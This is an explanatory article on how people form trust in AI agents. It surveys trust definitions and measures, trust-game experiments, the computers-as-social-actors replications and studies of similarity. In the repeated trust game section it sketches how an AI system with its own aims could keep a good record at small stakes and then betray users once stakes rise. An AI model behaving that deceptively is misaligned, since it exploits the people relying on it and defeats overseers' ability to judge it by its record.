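# How people form trust in AI agents, and whether an AI can win trust by social means

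## What trust in a machine means and how it is measured

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what an AI system does without being able to monitor or control it. The psychologists, engineers, economists and philosophers who study it took most of their ideas from older research on how people trust one another. People trust a surgeon largely for her skill, but they trust a friend because of likeness, familiarity, warmth and a shared past. Chatbots (programs that converse in ordinary language) and AI agents (programs that also carry out tasks for a user) are becoming more skilled, and they can also imitate much of friendship by storing earlier conversations and producing agreement, sympathy and jokes. Whether this imitation earns trust, and whether a very capable system could use it to gain influence over people, depends partly on evidence and partly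 on how one defines trust.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most psychologists start from a definition of trust that comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, expecting that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A manager who hands an employee an important account and leaves her to handle it is showing trust, because he will suffer if she does it badly. He wouldn't be showing trust if he read every email she sent, even if she did good work.

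People can cooperate without trusting each other. Two colleagues may cooperate only because their boss would punish either of them for cheating, so neither has much to fear from the other. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him enough to bring him any. This matters for machines in particular because early models of trust in automation dealt mainly with reliability, capability and predictability, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Those models included little about goodwill.

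Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from acting on it. Only the action carries risk. In their model, a person compares her trust with the risk she sees in the situation and acts only if the trust is greater. So someone might let an AI system book a restaurant but not surgery, even if she trusts it equally in both cases.

Reliance means acting on what a system says or does, whether or not one trusts it. A driver with no map who follows a navigation app she thinks is poor relies on it without trusting it.

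Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the other party that would justify trusting them. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of candidate qualities to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, which is why they wanted the question "do you trust them?" to be followed by "to do what?". Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a senior colleague may know the company thoroughly and keep every promise but have no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be sensible not to confess a mistake to him.

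People respond to how trustworthy a system seems to them. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, stress that a system can deserve trust and fail to get it, or get trust it doesn't deserve, since people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system really is, and it can be too high or too low. Li and colleagues use "misuse" for relying on an automated system so heavily that one ignores evidence against it, and "disuse" for refusing to use it at all. A friendly manner is weak evidence of accuracy. If it raises people's trust in a system they already judged correctly, it makes their judgement worse. If they were too suspicious to begin with, it might improve their judgement by luck.

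Psychologists also divide trust by its source into cognitive trust, which rests on judgments of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on feelings of care, liking or closeness. More generally, people judge others by their warmth, meaning how good their intentions seem, and their competence, meaning how able they seem to act on those intentions. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of Chinese adults, compares warmth and competence with the three factors of Mayer and colleagues. Competence corresponds to ability and warmth to benevolence. Integrity has no obvious counterpart, so the survey covers it with separate questions about privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability.

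Three more terms concern the relationship between a person and a machine. Social means are ways of gaining trust through that relationship, such as likeness, warmth, self-disclosure and shared history, rather than through demonstrated performance. Rapport is a felt connection between partners in a conversation, with mutual attention and ease. With a chatbot, researchers can record only the human's side of it. Rapport is also not the same as trust, since people can enjoy talking to a salesman without trusting him enough to buy anything. Influence is a change in what a person believes, feels or does that would not have happened without the AI. To show it, researchers need to compare people who talked to the AI with similar people who did not, or who talked to a different version of it. Influence doesn't require trust, because a good argument can persuade someone who thinks the speaker is dishonest.

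Mayer and colleagues expected an employee who finds that a new supervisor shares her attitudes to credit the supervisor with more benevolence. They also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when there is little evidence of benevolence, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties deal with each other. If these predictions carry over to machines, an AI that resembles its user should gain trust by seeming benevolent, and that impression should matter more after weeks of contact. But these were propositions rather than findings about people in organisations, and Mayer and colleagues warned that the model might not hold for relationships elsewhere.

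### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers, whose account Everett and colleagues summarise, argue that it is a mistake to speak of trusting an AI system. On their account, trusting someone means more than expecting a good result. It presupposes that the other party acts from goodwill, or at least responds to commitments. They argue that an AI system has no motives or commitments of the required kind, so people can only rely on it, much as they rely on a chair, which can collapse under them but can't betray them. One critic called the idea of trusting AI "conceptual nonsense". A practical worry is that people who see the software as the thing they trust may blame it when something goes wrong and forget the company that built it.

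The reply is that even if the philosophers are right about what the word means, people may still treat machines as things to trust, and experiments can test whether they do. Everett and colleagues think they do. They cite the theory that people apply social rules to computers, and a preprint (a paper that had not yet passed peer review) in which participants found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one. The moon is a weak comparison, though, because it performs no service that anyone could doubt. The result therefore leaves open whether "trust" means anything more here than it does in "I trust my brakes".

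In management research, Mayer and colleagues limited trust to dealings with a party "perceived to act and react with volition". In their example, a farmer who plants a crop and needs rain takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it, because there is nobody there to be vulnerable to. The definition depends on what a person perceives. Someone who regards a chatbot roughly as the farmer regards the weather is only taking a risk, but someone who believes the chatbot is looking out for her trusts it, even if the philosophers are right that nothing in the machine could look out for anyone. Her trust would then rest on a false belief, which is a good reason to call it unwarranted. It could still lead her to confide in the machine, follow its advice or give it her passwords, so researchers can study how such trust arises without first settling the dispute.

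### Asking people, and watching what they do with advice

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had participants chat with a chatbot and then asked how much they trusted it, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than they would trust other humans. The Chinese survey, with 2,187 respondents, used eight statements about AI in general. One of them, "I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions", is close to the willingness that Mayer and colleagues meant. Another, "I think AI is more trustworthy than humans", is about trustworthiness, and a respondent with a low opinion of AI could still agree with it if their opinion of humans was even lower.

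Trust scales often mix items on performance with items on morality. Everett and colleagues list twelve scales, with 3 to 40 items each, and classify half of them as covering both. One widely used scale includes the statements "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" and has no subscales. If a chatbot became friendlier but less accurate, its integrity ratings might rise while its reliability ratings fell, and the total would hardly change. One of the questionnaires also asks about the developers, which is reasonable because most chatbots have a company behind them, but this makes it harder to tell whom the respondent trusts.

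A worse problem for research on social means is that two of the scales include a part called "personal attachment", with items such as "I like using the system for decision making". If liking a system counts towards the trust score, making the system more likeable raises the score more or less by definition. An experiment on warmth that used such a scale would need to report that part separately for readers to learn much from it.

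Questionnaires have two further weaknesses. People risk nothing by ticking a box, and they may give whichever answer they think looks good. Li and colleagues note that a questionnaire given at the end of a session measures trust at only one moment, when it may have risen and fallen several times during the session.

Researchers also measure trust by what people do. They record whether participants comply with a system's recommendations, how often they agree with it, and which decisions they hand over to it. Mayer and colleagues suggested counting acts of monitoring too, with more monitoring scored as less trust, because someone who keeps checking has taken less of a risk. When the task is a numerical estimate, researchers can measure how far a participant moves toward the AI's advice. If she guesses that a jar holds 400 sweets, the AI advises 600, and she revises her guess to 500, she has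 moved half of the way and scores 0.5. She would score 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully.

All of these methods measure reliance, which has many causes. The participant may have changed her estimate because she trusted the AI, because 600 seemed plausible once she saw it, or because she wanted to finish quickly. When the advice is correct, following it may simply show good judgment. To detect excessive reliance, an experimenter has to include some bad advice and see who follows it.

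People sometimes report more trust in an AI system than their behaviour shows, and sometimes less. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say that they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high. They also cite a cross-cultural study, again a preprint, in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. Whether those participants appear to distrust AI therefore depends on whether trust is measured by their answers or their decisions. Some papers also classify a change of mind after hearing from an AI as behavioural trust, while others classify it as persuasion.

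### The trust game

Economists prefer to measure trust with money. In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced as the "investment game", one player sends money that the experimenter multiplies, and the other player decides how much to return. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues put an AI in the second seat. Their participant, the investor, starts with 100 points that convert into real money. She sends some number of them, x, to the AI, which is the trustee. The experimenter triples the sum, so the trustee receives 3x, and the trustee returns some amount y. The investor ends with

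100 − x + y.

If she sends 60 points, she keeps 40 and the trustee has 180. She ends with 130 if the trustee returns 90, and with 40 if it returns nothing. If it returns 60, a third of the 180, she ends with the 100 she started with.

The one-third mark doesn't depend on how much she sends. Write s for the share of the tripled sum that comes back, so that y = 3sx. Then she ends with

100 − x + 3sx = 100 + (3s − 1)x,

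and this is more than 100 only if s is greater than one third. She has to choose x before she knows s, so sending pays on average only if the share she *expects* is above one third. At an expected share of one half, every point she sends gains her half a point. At 30 per cent, every point sent loses her a tenth of a point.

Berg and colleagues ruled out the usual reasons for a trustee to return money (a reputation to protect, a contract, the threat of punishment). A trustee who cares only about money would therefore return nothing, and an investor who expects this should send nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 investors sent money, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the original experiment. Each player began with $10, and investors sent an average of $5.16, which was tripled to $15.48. Trustees returned $4.56 on average, or roughly 30 per cent,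 so investors on average got back slightly less than they sent.

The amount sent, x, may reflect more than trust. Because the formula is linear in x, an investor who cared only about her expected winnings would send everything if she expected more than a third back and nothing if she expected less (assuming that the share she expects doesn't change with the sum). But 25 of the 32 investors sent something in between. Fear of loss probably explains some of this, and kindness may explain some too. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, observe that trusting often doesn't pay in money and that people may get a "warm glow" from being kind. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, pointed out that studies using a single game assume such motives are absent, and he compared three games to separate them. This separation has been hard to reproduce in full.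 When Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated his design, trustees who had received the money automatically did not return significantly less than trustees whose investor had chosen to send it, so generous returns may have little to do with the investor's show of trust.

The amount people send also depends on how the game is set up. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 versions of the game with more than 23,000 participants and found that people send less to a simulated partner, and less when chance determines who gets paid. Sums from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare. It is more useful to compare groups within one experiment, where only the social cue differs.

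When the trustee is an AI, kindness may distort the measure of trust less, since presumably few people send money to benefit a chatbot. But Everett and colleagues note that money is unlikely to matter to an AI as it does to a person, so the investor has to guess the AI's aims or take the experimenter's word for them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that the AI's way of deciding was unknown and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. An investor who took the second statement literally would expect nothing back and send nothing. Any goodwill from the earlier chat has to counteract that statement, so if such a game finds no effect of friendliness, that is weaker evidence against one than it first appears.

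The game also involves only one small money transaction, so it may miss other kinds of trust. Someone might send a chatbot only 20 of her 100 points and then talk to it about her marriage for an hour.

Evidence on social trust in machines ranges from experiments lasting a few minutes to interviews with people who have talked to the same chatbot for years, and no single measure runs through all of it. Three questions apply to every part:

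1. Does a social cue, such as likeness, warmth or a shared past, raise trust in the AI?
2. Does the effect survive when people know that their partner is an AI?
3. Does the trust change what people do, or only what they report?

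## Theories of why people might trust a machine as they trust a person

Psychologists and engineers have proposed several ways that similarity, warmth or a shared past could make people trust a machine. Most of these theories are about liking, politeness or closeness, so they don't by themselves predict that people will make themselves vulnerable to an AI system. They also differ on whether social cues should still work on people who know they are dealing with an AI.

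### Computers as social actors

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues began repeating experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported that even experienced computer users judged computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) summarises other results from the same group. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) People rated a computer more favourably when the experimenter had called it their teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. They also thought a machine with a female voice knew more about love and one with a male voice knew more about computers.

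Reeves and Nass (1996) gave an evolutionary explanation in *The Media Equation*. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed an automatic way to tell a simulated person from a real one. A machine that talks or gives praise therefore sets off the ordinary social response. People can suppress it, as a viewer does when she reminds herself that a frightening film is only a film, but this takes effort and rarely lasts. Reeves and Nass counted 35 studies in support and claimed that the response appeared in every group they had tested, including technology experts. They insisted that it doesn't depend on mistaking the computer for a human, since people responded socially even while thinking it unreasonable to do so. If they are right, telling people they are talking to an AI should make little difference.

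Their best-known experiment tested politeness. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. In the experiment, a computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture and gave a 12-question test. It then told every participant that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. Participants rated the session either on that computer or on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other.

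In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. Both groups averaged 5.7. A sample of that size had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The original difference was much larger, so the result is strong evidence against an effect that large today, though the study could have missed a small one.

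The reason the effect disappeared is less clear. Heyselaar thinks it occurs only with new technology. The original participants used computers for email and word processing and had probably never used one that commented on their performance. On this view, people will also stop responding socially to chatbots once chatbots are familiar enough. Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that people now assume computers share data, and so were polite to both machines. The averages fit this second explanation quite well. The rating on the same computer barely changed between the two experiments, while the rating on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. But the 4.5 is an average from ten people and could easily have been low by chance.

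Other replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a later politeness study by Nass and colleagues using robots, and records it as failed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, found that a chatbot's conversational, human style of writing still increased social presence (the sense of being with someone), but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

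Defenders of the theory have several replies. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. Gambino and colleagues point out that Nass never expected the effect from every machine. The machine has to show enough social cues, and the user has to see it as the source of the messages rather than a channel for someone else's. They also suggest that participants in the failed tests may have been thinking carefully instead of responding automatically. Any of these replies could be true, but nobody has said how many cues are enough. The theory is hard to disprove if its defenders can blame a failed test on too few cues, too much thought or too much experience.

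Gambino and colleagues also propose a revision that is easier to test. People who have spent years with talking machines may have learned separate habits for dealing with them, and may now apply those habits as automatically as the ones they use with people. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that people become less polite to an AI during an interaction, and faster than they would with a person, but still judge polite systems more trustworthy.

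These experiments don't show that people trust computers, because a participant risked nothing by giving her computer tutor a generous rating. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the experiments typically used single sessions with simple computers that kept no record of the user, so they also provide little evidence about friendship with a machine.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

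In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a theory of anthropomorphism, which they defined as attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to anything that isn't human. This was a broader use of the word than that of Reeves and Nass, who dismissed anthropomorphism as a rare mistake. The psychologists proposed three causes, which would make people anthropomorphize more in some circumstances than in others. People know more about human minds than about any other kind, so they draw on that knowledge when something looks or behaves like a person. They also want to understand and predict what is around them, a motive called effectance, and guessing at intentions helps them do so. Finally, people want company, a motive called sociality, so a lonely person is more likely to look for it in a pet or a gadget.

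All three causes apply to chatbots. A chatbot talks like a person, its users mostly can't tell how it arrives at its answers, and it is available at any hour to people who have nobody else to talk to. The theory predicts that lonely people will see more of a mind in it than people with plenty of company, and that an erratic system will seem more human than a predictable one. If trust depends on seeing a mind, two users who receive the same friendly message should trust the system to different degrees, depending on how much of a mind each sees in it. Reeves and Nass wouldn't expect this difference, because in their account people's response doesn't depend on believing that the system has a mind.

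People who see a mind in a machine may still distrust it, because minds can have bad intentions. A user who thinks that a chatbot wants things may believe that it wants to help her or suspect that it wants her money. Curșeu and Radu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Machine*, a theoretical paper without new data, that people's reactions depend on how independently the system acts. They expect human-like cues to increase trust in a system that only assists, such as a chatbot that recommends products. When a system makes decisions by itself, they expect people to see its warmth as fake empathy and its skill as a threat. If they are right, friendliness will build less trust in AI agents than it did in earlier chatbots.

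Curșeu and Radu also cite four experiments in which human-like looks made robots seem warmer but not significantly more competent. A face or a name should therefore raise people's opinion of a system's goodwill without much changing their opinion of its ability. In other work they cite, perceived intelligence predicted anthropomorphism better than perceived emotional skill or appearance did. A very capable system might therefore seem like a person even if its designers never tried to make it charming.

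People can respond to a machine automatically and also hold a considered belief that it has a mind. Lombard and Xu, in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, treat mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary. Experimenters can try to separate the two by labelling the machine as an AI, which should weaken the belief more than the automatic response. The label won't separate them cleanly, though. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* argues that a label leaves the social cues in place but may change how people interpret them, so a joke that seemed kind from a stranger might seem calculated from a machine.

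### Likeness, familiarity and disclosure

Similarity-attraction theory grew out of experiments that the psychologist Donn Byrne began in the early 1960s. He asked students for their opinions on various issues and then showed them a questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly completed. Byrne had filled it in himself so that he could control how much it agreed with each student. Students liked the stranger more when a larger share of the answers matched their own. Byrne argued that agreement is rewarding because it supports a person's own view of the world.

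A chatbot can agree with everyone and copy each user's vocabulary. *Talking Past the Machine* describes a theory by Boyd and Markowitz in which this mirroring of language creates closeness and trust even though the machine has no mental states. Byrne's explanation makes a less certain prediction. If people enjoy agreement because it confirms their judgement, they should enjoy it less from a system that they know agrees with everybody, since its agreement doesn't tell them whether they are right. If they simply find agreement pleasant, knowing this shouldn't matter. In both cases liking still has to turn into trust, perhaps because people think that someone who shares their attitudes also wishes them well, as Mayer and colleagues expected of supervisors.

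Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even without any agreement or conversation. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People preferred the ones they had seen more often. A common explanation is that people process familiar things more easily and mistake that ease for liking. Someone who opens a chatbot every morning should therefore come to like it slightly more, even if its replies are dull. Labeling it as an AI shouldn't prevent this, since the effect occurs even with made-up words.

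Norton, Frost and Ariely argued in 2007 that familiarity breeds contempt, because the more people learn about someone, the more differences they tend to find. PCI RR's *Does familiarity really breed contempt?* describes a plan to repeat their work that reviewers accepted before any data existed. The two theories are compatible, because people learn nothing new about a nonsense word when they see it for the tenth time, but they keep learning about a new colleague. A chatbot that adapts to its user might become familiar without revealing unwelcome differences. It might also become boring, and Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's liking for a chatbot fell with each conversation.

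Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's theory of social penetration, from 1973, explains how two people become close. They start with safe topics and gradually move to more private ones. Each disclosure encourages a similar one in return, and the exchange continues as long as both people find that the rewards outweigh the drawbacks. On this theory, a chatbot that gradually confides in its users should lead them to confide in it, but one that describes its deepest fears in the first minute should put them off, as a stranger would.

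Between people, though, disclosure carries a risk. Someone who tells a friend that she drinks too much has given him something he could use against her, so confessing is an act of trust. A chatbot that says it felt lonely last night risks nothing, and what it says is almost certainly false. Its confession may still build as much trust as a person's if people respond to the form of a confession. But if they respond to the risk, the effect should disappear once they think about who is speaking. The user's own disclosures may be less affected. Gambino and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people benefited from emotional disclosure even when they believed that their partner was a chatbot. However, people can feel better after confessing without trusting the listener.

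### Trust in automation

Engineers first studied trust in machines among pilots and plant operators, who have to decide when to leave a task to a machine. In the standard model, published in 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They gave trust three bases. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably it does it. *Process* is how the system works and whether that suits the task. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model, except that a machine's purpose comes from its makers.

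A driver may trust a navigation app's performance because it has got her to work on time for a year, and its process because she knows it uses live traffic reports. She may still doubt its purpose if she suspects that the company earns money by sending drivers past certain shops. On this model, her trust should rise when the app succeeds and fall when it makes mistakes, and a friendly voice should matter only if she takes it as information about performance, process or purpose. She might well do so, since Lee and See allowed that people form trust through feeling as well as analysis. She could then take a warm voice as evidence of good purpose, although a company can give its app one whatever it plans to do with its customers.

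Some people may trust a machine because it isn't like a person. Li and colleagues describe a "machine heuristic", a tendency to see automated systems as safer and more trustworthy than humans. For people who think this way, human-like design would remove a reason for trust. For example, a bank customer who likes cash machines because they don't gossip may not want one that asks about her children.

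In Lee and See's model, a shared past serves simply as a record of performance. But the other party may have behaved well because they are trustworthy, or because they are waiting for a chance to steal something valuable.

### What a good record proves

A repeated version of the trust game shows how far people can rely on such a record. In each round the investor sends x points, which the game triples. An honest trustee returns half of the total and keeps the other 1.5x. A trustee who betrays the investor keeps all 3x, but the investor never sends him anything again.

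The trustee values the next round at d times the present one, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. One can read d as patience, or as the chance that there will be another round. If he is honest for ever, his total is

1.5x(1 + d + d² + …) = 1.5x/(1 − d).

A trustee who betrays the investor gets 3x once. If he stays honest, he gets 1.5x every round, which is worth 1.5x/(1 − d) in total, where d is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. Honesty pays at least as well as betrayal if d is at least 1/2, so a trustee who expects the relationship to last will behave well even if he cares nothing for the investor.

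Now suppose that in a single round the stake rises to k times the usual amount, and afterwards returns to x. An honest trustee keeps 1.5kx in that round and can look forward to 1.5x in each later one, worth 1.5x·d/(1 − d) in total. Betrayal brings in 3kx. So betrayal pays if

3kx > 1.5kx + 1.5x·d/(1 − d), that is, if k > d/(1 − d).

When d is 0.9, the threshold is 9. With a usual stake of 10 points, an honest trustee keeps 15 points a round, and his future rounds are worth 135. If the investor one day sends 100 points, the trustee takes 300 and leaves, because staying honest is worth only 285 (150 now plus 135 from future rounds).

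In the formula, d is the chance of another round, so d/(1 − d) is the number of further rounds the trustee can expect. He cheats when one stake is worth more than all the stakes he expects from those rounds.

An investor who has seen a trustee handle only small stakes can't tell whether he will keep a large one. For example, a group of 100 trustees might include 50 who are honest on principle, 30 who are selfish but patient, with d at 0.9, and 20 who are selfish and impatient, with d below 1/2. The impatient ones cheat in the first round and drop out, so the share of principled trustees rises from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent. The share then stays the same because the principled and the patient return exactly the same sums, and after a thousand rounds the investor knows no more than after one. If she then sends ten times the usual stake, the 30 selfish trustees among the remaining 80 will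 keep it.

People learn more about whether they can trust a friend when the stakes are high. A friend who once gave up a good job to look after someone has passed a much harder test than one who has returned a hundred borrowed pens. Many human friendships include some evidence of this kind, which is one reason a long shared past can be good grounds for trust.

The model assumes that the trustee cares only about his own points, and that the investor sees exactly what he returns, knows she is dealing with the same trustee throughout, and stops for good after one betrayal. It also assumes that the big stake surprises the trustee. If he expected it, he would have even more reason to behave well until it arrived. The threshold depends on how the two share the money. A trustee who returned only a third would gain more from each honest round and less from cheating, so the threshold would be 18 instead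 of 9.

There must also be no known last round. That round would be the same as the one-shot game, in which a selfish trustee can expect the investor to send nothing. He would then have no reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players don't reason so strictly. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which investments and returns both grew as the game went on, and trust then often fell suddenly near a known end.

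### When the trustee is an AI

A chatbot may have nothing to gain or lose by keeping a user's trust, but the company behind it earns money from users and can lose them. A user who relies on the threat of taking her business elsewhere is therefore relying on the company to value her future business over a short-term gain, whatever the chatbot says about caring for her. If the chatbot has no stake, its record is more like that of a bridge that has carried cars for years, which doesn't show whether the bridge can carry a tank.

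The model also assumed that the investor faces the same trustee in every round. But a company can replace an AI system overnight and keep its name, its manner and its stored notes about the user. The user may feel she has the same friend, even though part of its track record belongs to the previous system. Human friends change too, but they aren't usually replaced by a stranger who knows the history of the friendship.

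If thousands of people use copies of the same version of a system, each can learn from what happened to the others, and together they may have seen far more situations than any one friendship would cover. Reputation can also deter cheating. Suppose N users each stake x per round and all leave when one is cheated. Cheating one user is then worthwhile only if k exceeds N·d/(1 − d), which is 9,000 for a thousand users at d = 0.9. But this protection depends on users finding out and blaming the right party. It also fails if the system cheats everyone in the same round, because the gain is then N times as large too, and the threshold falls back to 9.

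An AI system that did pursue aims of its own might have less reason to be honest than the company has. If it expected its makers to replace it soon and didn't care about its successor, its d could be below 1/2, and the threat of losing future rounds wouldn't keep it honest even at ordinary stakes. If it cared about later versions as much as itself, it could be very patient, and its good record would then be weak evidence of how it would act when the stakes were high.

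Shared time is also weaker evidence of goodwill when it comes from a machine. A friend who spends every Thursday evening with someone gives up other ways to use that time, whereas a chatbot can spend the same evening with a million people. The user may feel equally close to both, but she has learned less about how much the chatbot would sacrifice for her.

The theories of how people come to trust make predictions that experiments could contradict:

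| Theory | Why people would trust an AI | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Social cues set off automatic social responses | Clear social cues have no effect on people who are responding without much thought |
| Anthropomorphism | People see a mind with good intentions | Trust does not depend on how much of a mind people see, and lonely people see no more of one than others do |
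| Similarity-attraction | Agreement and likeness are rewarding | People like an AI that shares their views no more than one that does not |
| Mere exposure | Familiar things are easier to process, and people like them for it | Liking stays flat or falls as contact is repeated, though nothing unpleasant happens |
| Social penetration | Gradual mutual disclosure builds closeness | An AI that confides in its users gets no more confidences or closeness than one that does not |
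| Trust in automation | People learn about performance, process and purpose | A social cue raises trust although it changes nobody's view of any of the three |

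## Experiments on similarity and agreement

People trust strangers more when the strangers look like them, even if they don't notice the resemblance. DeBruine (2002), in *Facial resemblance enhances trust*, had students play a simple trust game with partners they knew only from a photograph. She had blended some of the faces with the student's own. Students trusted these partners more than two-thirds of the time, but partners with unfamiliar faces only half the time, according to McMaster Daily News' *Facing the truth*. Another 24 students, whose features weren't in any of the photographs, saw the same faces and showed no such preference, so the effect wasn't due to the blended faces being more appealing to everyone. Blends with celebrities such as Ben Affleck had no effect, which suggests familiarity wasn't the reason either.

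The resemblance made students more trusting, but it did not make them any less likely to betray a partner who had trusted them.

DeBruine's explanation is that a similar face suggests a shared ancestor, and people have reasons to cooperate with relatives. This fits a 2005 follow-up in which students found lookalike faces more trustworthy but were put off by them when choosing someone for a short-term relationship. None of the students had noticed their own features in the pictures, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy*. A chatbot has no ancestors, so if DeBruine is right, an avatar that resembles its user would gain trust only if people respond to resemblance even when kinship is impossible.

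Facial resemblance can also affect decisions that people care about. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, blended politicians' faces with those of more than 1,000 American voters in three studies, and voters leaned towards candidates who subtly resembled them. In the study of George Bush and John Kerry, however, the resemblance influenced weak partisans and independents but not strong partisans. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, a commentary on the paper, interprets the results as a sign that a candidate's appearance can have little effect on an election.

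### Personality and speaking style

Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?*, tested whether similarity still influences people when it plainly comes from a machine. Extroverted and introverted participants visited a bookselling website and listened to book reviews in a synthetic voice. The voice was either loud and fast, like an extrovert's, or quieter and slower, like an introvert's. Participants preferred the voice that matched their own personality. They also thought better of the reviews and the reviewer when the voice matched, although the words were the same.

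*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work along these lines. In one experiment, listeners felt a stronger social presence when a voice's personality matched their own. In another, customers gave better evaluations to a shopping chatbot whose personality resembled theirs. These experiments measured liking and engagement, not trust.

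One experiment on speaking style did measure trust. Hoegen and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, built a voice agent that could adapt its wording and intonation to the speaker's. Thirty people talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes. Those with a "high consideration" style, who tend to leave pauses and let others finish, found the agent more trustworthy when it matched them. Those with a "high involvement" style, who talk quickly and overlap with others, did not. With so few people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

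### Values

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, varied how closely an agent's values matched the user's. The 89 participants, aged 22 to 32, completed a questionnaire that ranks ten values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Each participant then met five agents. The first promoted the participant's two highest values, the second promoted the next two, and so on down the list. In an imagined hostage rescue, every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended armour, then added advice that expressed its values. An agent promoting security and self-direction, for example, advised handing the kidnapper to the police under national security laws but left the choice of equipment to the participant.

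The matching didn't work. Participants thought the second agent shared more of their values than the first did. The researchers therefore abandoned the five categories and compared how similar each agent seemed with how much participants trusted it. The two ratings rose together, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.46. Ignoring ties, in a random pair of responses, the agent that seemed more similar was also trusted more about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a simple regression, perceived similarity accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in trust.

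Trust may lead people to see an agent's values as similar to their own, so this correlation does not prove that shared values produce trust. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) had people play with trustworthy and untrustworthy partners, and found that people saw the trustworthy partners' faces as more like their own. Participants in the hostage scenario may likewise have trusted an agent because its advice sounded sensible, and then decided that it shared their values. Part of the correlation could also come from people who give high ratings to everything, since Mehrotra and colleagues pooled 436 ratings from 89 people.

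When choosing an agent to take into the building, more than 72 per cent of participants picked the one they had ranked highest on both similarity and trust. However, they faced no real risk of being shot if the agent was wrong.

*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) successfully varied an AI's values and recorded people's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Some people got no advice, some got advice from an AI with ethical values like theirs, and some got advice from an AI with different values. The AI with different values had the larger overall effect on decisions. But when people disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their minds if its values were like theirs.

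The two results are compatible because a dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 cases the similar AI disagrees with someone in 10 and changes their mind in 4 of those, while the dissimilar AI disagrees in 50 and changes their mind in 10. The similar AI is twice as persuasive per disagreement (40 per cent against 20) but changes fewer decisions.

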